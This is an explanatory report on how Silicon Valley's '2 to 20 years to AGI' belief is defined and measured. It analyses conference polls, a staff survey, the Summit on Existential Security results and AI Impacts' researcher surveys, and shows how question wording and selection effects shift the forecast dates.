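# Short AGI timelines in Silicon Valley: how the beliefs are measured and how they affect planning

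## What "2 to 20 years to AGI" means and whose belief it is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Unlike a program that only plays chess or translates, an AGI could draft a contract, debug software, plan an experiment and learn a new trade, as an educated person can. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several rivals have made building it their stated goal. Many technologists and investors in and around Silicon Valley expect it within 2 to 20 years. Some people think it is already here. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions a piece in *Nature* that February which argued that the best current systems count as AGI. Someone who expects AGI in a few years has reason to choose a career, save, invest and plan a family differently. Before asking whether people do so, one has to know what they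 believe, and "2 to 20 years" is an unclear statement of that belief.

"2 to 20 years to AGI" is hard to interpret partly because people define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." According to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A system could meet one of these definitions years before it met another.

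The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender take this as a reason to distrust the whole idea. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions tend to suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. Ord replies by comparing AGI to a cloud that hikers climb into. They cannot name the step at which they entered it, but "inside the cloud" was still a useful idea when they packed ropes for the poor visibility. He concedes that the idea gets less useful as the mist closes in, and thinks the same is happening to the idea of AGI now.

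Ord seems right that a vague threshold can still be worth forecasting, but the vagueness makes it hard to compare different people's forecasts. Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI* reports that Richard Socher, an AI entrepreneur, expected AGI in three to five years if it means automating 80% of jobs, but in 10 to 200 years if it means a machine that learns like a human and matches people's visual, motor and logical intelligence. His two definitions together produce a wider range than "2 to 20 years". In large surveys of AI researchers, a change of wording can also move the forecast date by decades.

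In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a tighter definition: a machine that could handle 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of these numbers changes the forecast, but hardly anyone who names a year in conversation has specified them.

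### Timelines, median years and remaining time

A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when a stated AI milestone will be reached. It rests, at least implicitly, on a set of probabilities, one for each year and perhaps one for never. People usually reduce these to a single number and rarely say how that number summarizes the probabilities.

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note, tentatively suggests that most people who say "I have a two-year timeline" mean the median. For one forecaster, the median is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived; for a group, it is the middle of the members' answers. The average doesn't work for anyone who gives AGI even a small chance of never arriving, because "never" cannot be averaged with a date, so the average waiting time is infinite or undefined. The median still works as long as they think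 AGI is more likely than not to arrive eventually. One reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, the single most likely year, and that this makes timelines sound shorter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the early 2026 version that Ord discusses, the likeliest year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance at each end, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His forecast could fairly have been reported as two years, four years, or somewhere between one and twenty-five years.

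Remaining time is the forecast year minus the year the forecast was made. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030, made in 2026, leaves four years. The difference between remaining time and forecast year matters when comparing forecasts made at different times. Someone who answers "ten years" in both 2016 and 2026 has kept the remaining time the same but moved the forecast year from 2026 to 2036.

Predictions of this sort are about as old as the field. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years (The Next Web, 2023). Muehlhauser places the peak of the early hype between 1956 and 1973, though he found that later writers often exaggerate it. When Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists for a 1973 paper, almost all of them put human-level computing more than twenty years off, and for some time afterwards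 few experts treated it as a medium-term prospect. In 2009, a poll of 21 people at an AGI conference produced median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) cautions that people who attend such a conference are probably optimistic about the date. Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea when a technology will come may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner looks reckless without a clear path and anything later looks overconfident. That habit could explain some of today's 20-year forecasts, but not the 2-year ones.

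### Where the phrase comes from

No known survey is the source of "2 to 20 years". The closest published wording comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and company heads on a podcast with a large following in the industry. In a June essay on why he did not think AGI was right around the corner, Patel (2025) wrote, "Some guests think it's 20 years away - others 2 years." He was describing conversations with guests he had chosen, and he had not asked them all the same question or counted their answers.

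Other forecasts fall in the same range. Later that year Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode titled "AGI is still a decade away". A month after that, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company, told Patel that AI that learns like a human and then surpasses humans was 5 to 20 years away. Business Insider reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also said 5 to 20 years. Ord illustrates the range of views with Dario Amodei and Ege Erdil. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

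"2 to 20 years to AGI" is a fair summary of many statements, but nobody has surveyed a sample of people using a fixed definition of AGI and found that a known share of their answers fell in that range.

### Three things it can mean

When one person gives "2 to 20 years" as their own view, the range expresses their uncertainty. *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which spreads the middle half of the probability over 18 years. Ord is even less sure. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* attributes a range of 2028 to 2043 to Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, with a stated confidence of 90%. That confidence level makes the range usable.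 Hinton's "5 to 20 years" sounds similar, but a listener cannot tell how surprised he would be if AGI had not arrived by year 25.

The same words may also describe how far people's best guesses differ within a group, as they do in Patel's sentence. We can't tell from it how sure any of the guests were, and the spread of a group's guesses is a poor guide to that. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who work on AI and other extreme risks, the middle half of the respondents' median years ran only from about 2032 to 2037, a far narrower range than most of the individual forecasts above. People can agree on a midpoint while each remains very unsure. Their forecasts can also have much in common even when the midpoints differ. In forecasts from 2023 that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave very different medians for AI able to replace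 99% of fully remote jobs, yet their curves overlapped heavily.

The phrase can also simply describe the range of people's public remarks. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) described a burst of such remarks from company leaders early that year. At the cautious end, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Davos that AGI would take "years, if not decades". Remarks like these don't include probabilities, refer to different milestones, and are still repeated after some of the predicted time has passed. Ord points out that people worried about AI talk about the next few years because an early arrival would be so important, while more conservative speakers talk about 10 to 20 years because that seems likelier to them. Two people with identical probabilities could therefore seem to disagree.

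These differences matter for planning. A person who is unsure whether AGI is 2 or 20 years away has reason to hedge by keeping both a pension and some freedom to change course. If a group is split between firm believers in 2 years and firm believers in 20, some members are probably making drastic changes and others none. We can infer very little about anybody's behaviour from a range that spans public remarks.

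### A worked example

Under the first meaning, the range can be converted into probabilities. If one person's 10th percentile is 2 years and their 90th is 20, they see a 10% chance that AGI comes within 2 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20. Working out their probabilities for other dates requires a curve.

A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that people think about in multiples, because half the median and double the median are equally far from the centre on a logarithmic scale. With 2 and 20 years as the 10th and 90th percentiles, the natural logarithms are about 0.693 and 2.996, and their midpoint of 1.844 gives a median of √(2 × 20), or about 6.3 years. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm,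 called sigma, is (2.996 − 1.844) ÷ 1.28, or about 0.90.

This curve gives about a 40% chance of AGI within 5 years, because the logarithm of 5, 1.609, is 0.26 standard deviations below the middle, and about 40% of a bell curve lies below that point. The same calculation gives about 70% for 10 years. The most likely time is 2.8 years, the median is about 6 and the average is 9.5, so this person could truthfully claim a three-year, six-year or nine-year timeline.

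The choice of curve is an assumption that strongly affects the probabilities between the two endpoints. Someone could accept the same endpoints but spread the middle 80% evenly between them.

| | Lognormal curve | Even spread from 2 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.3 years | 11 years |
| Chance within 5 years | about 40% | about 23% |
| Chance within 10 years | about 70% | about 46% |

The first column has some support. Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal" because recent progress has come from increasing the computing power used to train the leading systems more than fourfold a year. He thinks supplies of chips, electricity and money cannot sustain that growth beyond this decade. If he is right, the yearly chance of AGI is high now and falls after 2030. The individual forecasts that Ord collects have the same early peak and long tail. But someone who expects the hard problems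 to be solved slowly could reasonably prefer a later peak. This arithmetic also does not apply when "2 to 20 years" is used to summarize other people's remarks, since nobody has shown that 2 and 20 are the 10th and 90th percentiles of any distribution.

### Who counts as "Silicon Valley"

The label covers at least four groups, and not all of them are in California. The leaders of AI companies are the most vocal. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in early 2025 they were predicting AGI in 2 to 5 years. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis, whose company is based in London, gave two to three years in 2026. Leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have investors to persuade, and sceptics about AGI seldom lead companies that are trying to build it.

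The views of laboratory employees are harder to find out, and much of what outsiders know about them is second-hand. For example, in testimony to the Canadian Parliament on openparliament.ca, apparently from around the start of 2024, a witness reported that people in the leading laboratories typically expected human-level AI in two to five years. The witness did not say how many people that was or how they were chosen.

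Founders and investors are a much larger and more mixed group. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said AGI was "coming very, very soon" when he helped to announce the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025. Many others fund or build AI products without needing a view about AGI, because a tool that saves an accountant two hours a day can make money whether or not AGI arrives soon. Investing in AI therefore doesn't show that someone believes in short timelines.

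The Bay Area's AI safety community, which includes Kokotajlo, is made up of researchers, forecasters and funders who worry about what advanced AI could do. Its members are more likely than the other groups to publish probabilities, and many have no product to sell. But this community also has a selection effect (the people who answer differ from the group they are taken to represent), because believing that AGI may come soon is one of the main reasons to join.

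The four groups share friends, employers and podcasts, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in 2016 when he examined a collection of published individual forecasts. About 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

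Silicon Valley's timelines can be compared with those of three outside groups: academic AI researchers, forecasters and the general public. Academic AI researchers know the technology, and many have no stake in AGI, but publishing papers about algorithms does not train them to forecast. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, their median year for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047. Forecasters are chosen, or choose themselves, for skill at predicting events. They range from users of the prediction site Metaculus, who seem unusually keen on AI, to superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments but often know less about AI. Their skill has mostly been tested on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. The general public knows the least about the technology, but a properly drawn sample of it is the only group here whose membership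 does not depend on an interest in AI.

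## Polls of founders, investors and AI conference attendees

Few polls have asked the people who found and fund AI companies when they expect AGI. The best known comes from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a twice-yearly conference that the technology newsletter Newcomer hosts with two startup founders. Other figures come from a gathering of AI safety leaders and from the staff of one company. All of these results depend heavily on who was polled and on the exact question.

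### The Cerebral Valley polls

Newcomer polled its guests before the November 2025 summit in San Francisco, and the hosts tried to guess the answers onstage. *What insiders really think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reported that more than 300 attendees answered anonymously. Most were founders of AI companies. Investors were the next largest group, followed by other industry professionals, such as engineers and product leaders, and members of the media.

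For the AGI question, respondents predicted the year in which "an independent committee of experts, as dictated by the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement," would declare that we have reached AGI. Heath reports in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, a syndicated version of the same post, that the top answer was 2030.

That answer predicts when a committee will declare AGI, so it is hard to read as a forecast about technology. The committee is part of a contract that attaches commercial consequences to declaring AGI, and Heath was still waiting for either company to say who would sit on it or how the members would decide. A founder who expected AGI in 2027 and then three years of legal argument would answer 2030. So would an investor who expected a declaration in 2030 for business reasons but AGI itself in 2040. A five-year wait would seem pessimistic only to people used to very short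 timelines. Heath took the result as a sign that attendees doubted models would improve much in the near term, though he acknowledged that the complicated procedure could have affected it.

The top answer can also differ from the median. If 25 of 100 respondents name 2030, 15 name earlier years and 60 name later ones, the top answer is 2030, but the median is later, possibly by a decade or more. If 60 name earlier years and 15 later ones, the top answer is still 2030, but the median is earlier. The published results give medians for OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's market value but only the top answer for AGI, so they don't show whether the rest of the audience mostly chose earlier or later years. People who are unsure of a date also tend to pick a round number, such as 2030.

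The number of respondents is a little doubtful. Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* gives the attendance as "300-plus". Either nearly everyone filled in the survey, which would be unusual, or Heath's figure is the attendance.

On the eve of the March 2023 summit, Newcomer's *Hello, From Cerebral Valley* had asked a plainer question. It invited newsletter readers to say anonymously when they thought AGI would "come into being". The question didn't define AGI, but it did ask about AGI directly. If Newcomer published the answers, they are hard to find.

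The later summits provide little information about when attendees expect AGI. At the London edition in June 2026, 57 attendees completed an anonymous survey. According to Newcomer's *CVAI London*, 51% thought AI was in a bubble that would not burst that year, 5% thought it was about to burst, and the rest saw no bubble. The free part of the results contains no AGI date. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, opened the day by saying that we have probably reached AGI already. The summit returned to San Francisco on November 12, 2026, but no poll results from it had been found by early December.

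### The Summit on Existential Security

A survey of people who work on the dangers of AI produced much more usable numbers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to name the year by which they saw a 50% chance that "we will have developed AGI". They published the answers of the 59 who consented.

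The organisers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts as fully automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told people to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so an accountant's job would count even if every firm still employed human accountants.

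The median answer was 2033 and the mean 2034, with answers ranging from 2027 to 2045. The middle half fell between 2031 and 2036 according to the organisers' table, though one reader estimated 2032 to 2037. Twenty-two percent of respondents thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% thought it did by 2035. An optional question asked for the year by which AGI had a 25% chance of arriving. The 48 people who answered it gave a median of 2030, with answers from 2026 to 2040.

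These two medians, 4 and 7 years from 2026, allow a rough test of "2 to 20 years" against a real group. A person who matched both medians would give AGI a 25% chance within 4 years and a 50% chance within 7. If their uncertainty follows the lognormal curve described earlier, sigma is (ln 7 − ln 4) ÷ 0.674, or about 0.83, because the 25th percentile of a bell curve is 0.674 standard deviations below the middle. Their 10th percentile is then about 2.4 years and their 90th about 20.

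A typical attendee's uncertainty could well have spanned 2 to 20 years, even though the attendees' best guesses were close together. The 20-year upper end comes mostly from the assumed curve, because the survey did not ask about any probability above 50%. The two medians also come from slightly different sets of people.

The definition of AGI here also covers physical work, since more than 90% of roles must include a good deal of it, and several respondents said this had pushed their dates back. One, who expected robots to be the last obstacle, would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. If that adjustment were typical, the group's median for purely cognitive AGI would be between 2030 and 2032.

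#### The argument over who was invited

When the organisers published the results, one reader objected that they had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of its central figures, and then polled them. The reader guessed that this cluster makes up perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views but thought the memos had less influence than the reader implied. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

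The complaint about the memos was mainly aimed at the survey's questions on priorities, where it is stronger. Several popular memos argued for more work on the danger that people could use AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents then wanted more resources for that work. It is less clear how the memos would have changed anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Another reader pointed out a selection effect in the AI safety community itself, which is the bigger problem for the dates. That reader added that people who worry mainly about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. This selection happens years before invitations go out, so a more varied guest list drawn from the same field would only partly correct it. A third reader named five groups the summit might have missed, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners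 for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

Selection bias is a much bigger problem than sampling error. If the 59 respondents had been a random sample of some larger population, the usual margin of error would still put that population's median between 2031 and 2036. But no one can say which population they represent.

The survey provides rare evidence of a link between timelines and planning. Respondents whose median date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards devoting more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with ours, while those with later medians leaned substantially towards devoting fewer. This difference suggests that respondents took their dates seriously, although advising a community on how to use its money and effort is easier than rearranging one's own life. The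 link between timelines and pessimism was weaker. People with earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### An early staff survey and the pull of a published forecast

Surveys of AI companies' own staff are even rarer. An early one is from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, which polled its employees in April 2023 (Conjecture, 2023). Of the 23 people who responded, five skipped the AGI question, one of them because they rejected its premise. The other 18 gave a range of years, using the definition of AGI and the adjustable probability curve from a Metaculus question.

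Most respondents chose 2030 or 2035 as their median year for AGI, then 7 and 12 years away. Individual medians ranged from 2027 to 2035. The years by which respondents were 75% confident AGI would arrive varied far more, from 2029 to 2300, with a middle value of 2039.

At the time, the combined forecast of Metaculus users was 2031. Conjecture thought its staff had probably anchored on that year, meaning that seeing it had pulled their own estimates towards it. If so, the 18 answers added little independent evidence.

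The Metaculus forecast may plausibly have influenced the answers of Conjecture's staff, but the survey cannot confirm that it did. The staff and Metaculus users followed the same news and read many of the same arguments, so they could have reached similar dates independently. The two peaks also fell on multiples of five instead of on 2031, which suggests a preference for round numbers as much as copying. To separate these explanations, Conjecture would have had to show the forecast to a random half of its staff and compare the two halves' answers. With 18 people, that comparison would have detected only a very large effect.

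The same doubt applies to every later poll of people who follow AI closely, because by 2026 anyone attending an AI conference had heard dozens of AGI dates from podcasts, company heads and forecasters.

### Conversations at The Curve

In October 2026, a few hundred AI researchers, laboratory executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists met in Berkeley for The Curve, the annual conference of the Golden Gate Institute for AI. The internet activist and author Eli Pariser described the event in a guest post for the organisers. He reported conversations from the conference but did not count how many attendees held each view.

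Pariser (2026) wrote in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that timelines felt "uncomfortably short". One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of a laboratory's code in early 2027, run most of its experiments by the middle of the year and set its research agenda by the end. Most of the people Pariser spoke with seemed to accept this schedule and to think that, unless something changed, the process would begin in three to six months. A friend at a major laboratory said the companies all had plans for controlling their systems for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable plan for what came after.

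Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute, told the conference that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". She described a "minimum viable superintelligence", an AI that handles text, images and other kinds of input, works on its own for long periods, and keeps learning and improving. It could be much better than every human at many things and still be poor at braiding a child's hair. Toner expected it "soon", which Pariser puts at maybe 5 to 10 years. Many others at the conference expected it sooner.

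Toner's estimate of five to ten years from October 2026 gives a range of 2031 to 2036, the same as the middle half of answers to the Summit on Existential Security's survey. The match means less because the two milestones differ. Toner's system would have to surpass people at many tasks, but it could fail at some ordinary jobs that the summit's definition includes. It might arrive before or after AGI as the summit defines it, so her estimate cannot be converted into an AGI date.

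The panel scenarios are even weaker evidence, because panellists can discuss a premise without believing it. Another session was based on the premise that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027. Pariser warned that he had seen only a small part of the event and that his interests had shaped what he noticed. His account is good evidence that very short timelines were a normal topic of conversation at The Curve, but not of how many people there would have put a 50% chance on any of them.

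### What anonymity adds

Anonymous polls remove most of the pressures that can make people's public AGI timelines shorter or longer than their private ones. A founder who is raising money may not want to tell investors that progress will be slow, and an employee of an AI laboratory may not want to contradict the chief executive. Others may expect AGI in 2028 but keep quiet because they fear sounding like cranks.

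The Cerebral Valley organisers wrote after the 2025 summit that their "bullish audience was a bit more restrained when given anonymity". In *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears*, Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) likewise found some guests more cautious in private than onstage. Both accounts rely on the same example, a question about OpenAI's revenue. Respondents expected it to grow from about $20 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026, more slowly than many boosters were predicting. Neither account makes the same claim about AGI.

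The speakers and the survey respondents were also different groups. Fifteen founders, executives and investors spoke onstage, along with San Francisco's mayor, while the survey drew on a much larger audience. That audience may have been less optimistic than the speakers all along. Measuring the effect of anonymity would require asking similar people the same question, some anonymously and some by name.

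Much of The Curve conference, by contrast, followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule protects a laboratory employee from being named in the press, but colleagues and potential employers in the room can still judge them for what they say, so the pressure to hold a respectable timeline remains.

Anonymity also makes it impossible to ask the same founders in 2027 whether they have changed their minds, or to check in 2030 which of them were right. The published Cerebral Valley results do not separate founders from investors, so we cannot tell whether the founders expected AGI sooner than the investors did.

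### What selection effects take away

Attendance at these events is far from random. The November 2026 Cerebral Valley summit was invitation-only, and Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* promoted it as a place for top founders, senior investors, and media people and influencers "who get what's going on in AI". Ticket prices also affected who came. Founders paid $199, most other guests $1,299, and people in professional services or business development $2,999, according to Renbarger's *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby* (2026). A poll of the attendees gives extra weight to founders because the organisers wanted more of them there.

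Uneven attendance can shift a poll's median by many years. Suppose that 40% of the people working on AI in the Bay Area expect AGI in 2031 and 60% expect it in 2045, so the median is 2045. If the first group is three times as likely to attend an AI conference and answer its poll, there will be 120 respondents from the first group for every 60 from the second. Two-thirds of the answers will then be 2031, which makes the poll's median 2031, 14 years earlier than the median for the whole group, even if everyone answers honestly. Polling ten times as many people in the same way would not correct the error.

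Selection almost certainly makes the dates earlier at a safety conference, but its effect at Cerebral Valley is harder to guess. Guests there have bet their careers or their funds on AI, which suggests optimism, but many of them sell products that depend on customers still employing people. Winston Weinberg, whose company Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers, told the 2025 summit that he did not expect AI to replace most white-collar work in the next few years. A founder like Weinberg can be very optimistic about AI and still have a commercial reason, as well as good practical reasons, to doubt that AGI is close.

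Panels recruited in other ways can give very different dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that in 2026 the median forecast from LEAP, a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, was 2050 for its own definition of AGI, 17 years later than the summit's median. Some of that gap comes from the different definitions, but the difference in membership probably matters too.

### The missing survey

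There is no known representative survey of AGI timelines among Silicon Valley's founders, investors, engineers or laboratory staff. Other polls cover a similar subject or a similar group of people, but not both. In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, canvassed 328 experts and analysts, of whom 231 answered its questions about AGI. They split almost evenly on whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Like the Cerebral Valley question, this one was about when others would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be years after it did. The respondents were also a mixed group of experts with no special connection to Silicon Valley.

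More recent polls have often focused on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This preference doesn't reveal their timelines, because someone could hold it whether they expected AGI in 3 years or 30.

Some investors publish their own forecasts. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* for 2026 with "AGI 2027", though Lee points out that Benaich did not define AGI. One investor's forecast is weak evidence of what investors in general expect, and those who expect nothing dramatic have less reason to publish a date.

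A representative survey would be feasible. Researchers could draw names at random from lists of venture-backed companies, investment firms and laboratory employees, give everyone the same definition of AGI, and ask for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. They would also need to report how many people did not respond, since busy people with no interest in AGI would be the most likely to ignore the email. Laboratory staff would be the hardest to survey because their employers have little reason to share a staff list, and an employee who knows about an unreleased model might be unable to answer honestly without revealing confidential information.

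## Large surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, comes much closer to a representative survey than the Valley polls do, but it covers a different group. The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts new questions to one standing panel every month.

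The best-known dates from both projects fall close to 2050, well over a decade later than the 2033 median at the Summit on Existential Security. Such dates are fragile, though. In ESPAI, two randomly chosen groups of researchers gave dates 69 years apart for what looks like nearly the same event, so the gap between the surveys and the Summit may not mean that people in and around the Valley are more excitable than everyone else.

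### How ESPAI turns answers into a date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five major AI conferences or in one journal, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and emailed all of those. 1,607 emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered.

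The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. The organisers also tested payment on two small pilot groups. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered that amount to everyone.

People were randomly assigned to different versions of the survey questions. Of the respondents, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered one about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human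 is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

A separate random split determined which of two question formats each person received. In the fixed-probability version, people gave the number of years within which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. In the fixed-year version, they gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in an early survey, which AI Impacts has kept so that results remain comparable across surveys.

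Each person therefore supplied three points, each pairing a time with a probability. To combine the two versions, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points. They used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control it: a shape, k, and a scale in years, θ. If F(t) is the curve's probability that the milestone has arrived within t years, and the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer picks the k and θ that minimise

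(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

Someone might see a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years comes close, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. Some other people's answers fit much less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points.

Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%, which is different from the median of the researchers' individual 50% years. If three people give a milestone a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050, the mean is 35%, although two of the three think it very unlikely.

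Averaging the years themselves would be worse because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was therefore about 784,000.

### What the researchers answered in 2023

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

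The surveyed researchers did not rule out the Valley's "2 to 20 years". Their forecasts put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2046, twenty years from now, at just under half, and the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by then at less than a fifth.

The raw answers are easier to interpret than the fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answer to each version of the question. Converted into calendar years, they show how much the wording mattered:

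| | Asked for the year of a 50% chance | Asked for the chance by a given year |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2043 | 50% by 2063 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2093 | 10% by 2073 |

Respondents were randomly assigned to versions of the question, so the groups that gave these four answers should have held similar beliefs about AI. The differences between the answers come almost entirely from the questions.

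Asking respondents for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years to 34 in the fitted curves. Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so they gave the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

Researchers also disagreed widely when asked the same question. When AI Impacts asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away (2030 to 2073). Few researchers seem to have realised how far apart they were. Asked separately how much their views on HLMI timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and 10% "a lot".

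### Why every job comes 69 years after every task

An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), it is hard to see which occupation could still be out of reach. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. Yet FAOL was forecast more than sixty years after HLMI in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the gap is not peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones, some of which can be tested with their own data.

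One possible explanation for the later dates given to full automation of labor (FAOL) is that only the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told people to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. Someone who feared a world war or a ban on AI research might therefore give FAOL a later date. In the fixed-year questions, people gave HLMI a mean probability of 18.3% within 10 years and 34.7% within 20, but gave FAOL only 6.0% and 12.3%. For disruption to explain this whole gap, they would have to think science had only about a one-in-three chance of avoiding a major disruption in the next decade, and hardly anyone believes the chance is that low.

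Doubts about robots doing physical work don't seem to explain the late FAOL dates, though "every occupation" may bring plumbers and nurses to mind while "every task" may sound like something done at a computer. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and then healthcare practitioners and technical health workers. If doubts about physical work were driving the late dates, builders and electricians should have ranked far higher. Researchers may think their own jobs are especially hard.

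The questions that preceded the FAOL question may also have affected the answers. The survey first asked respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked about all occupations. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" does not. Neither the raw answers nor the fitted curves can confirm this, but AI Impacts could easily test it by omitting the list of jobs for a random half of respondents.

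Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and answered when workers would actually lose their jobs. Adamczewski found that in respondents' fitted curves for FAOL, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, while the HLMI answers do not split this way. Different readings of the question could explain the split, but so could a real disagreement about whether some jobs will always be impossible to automate.

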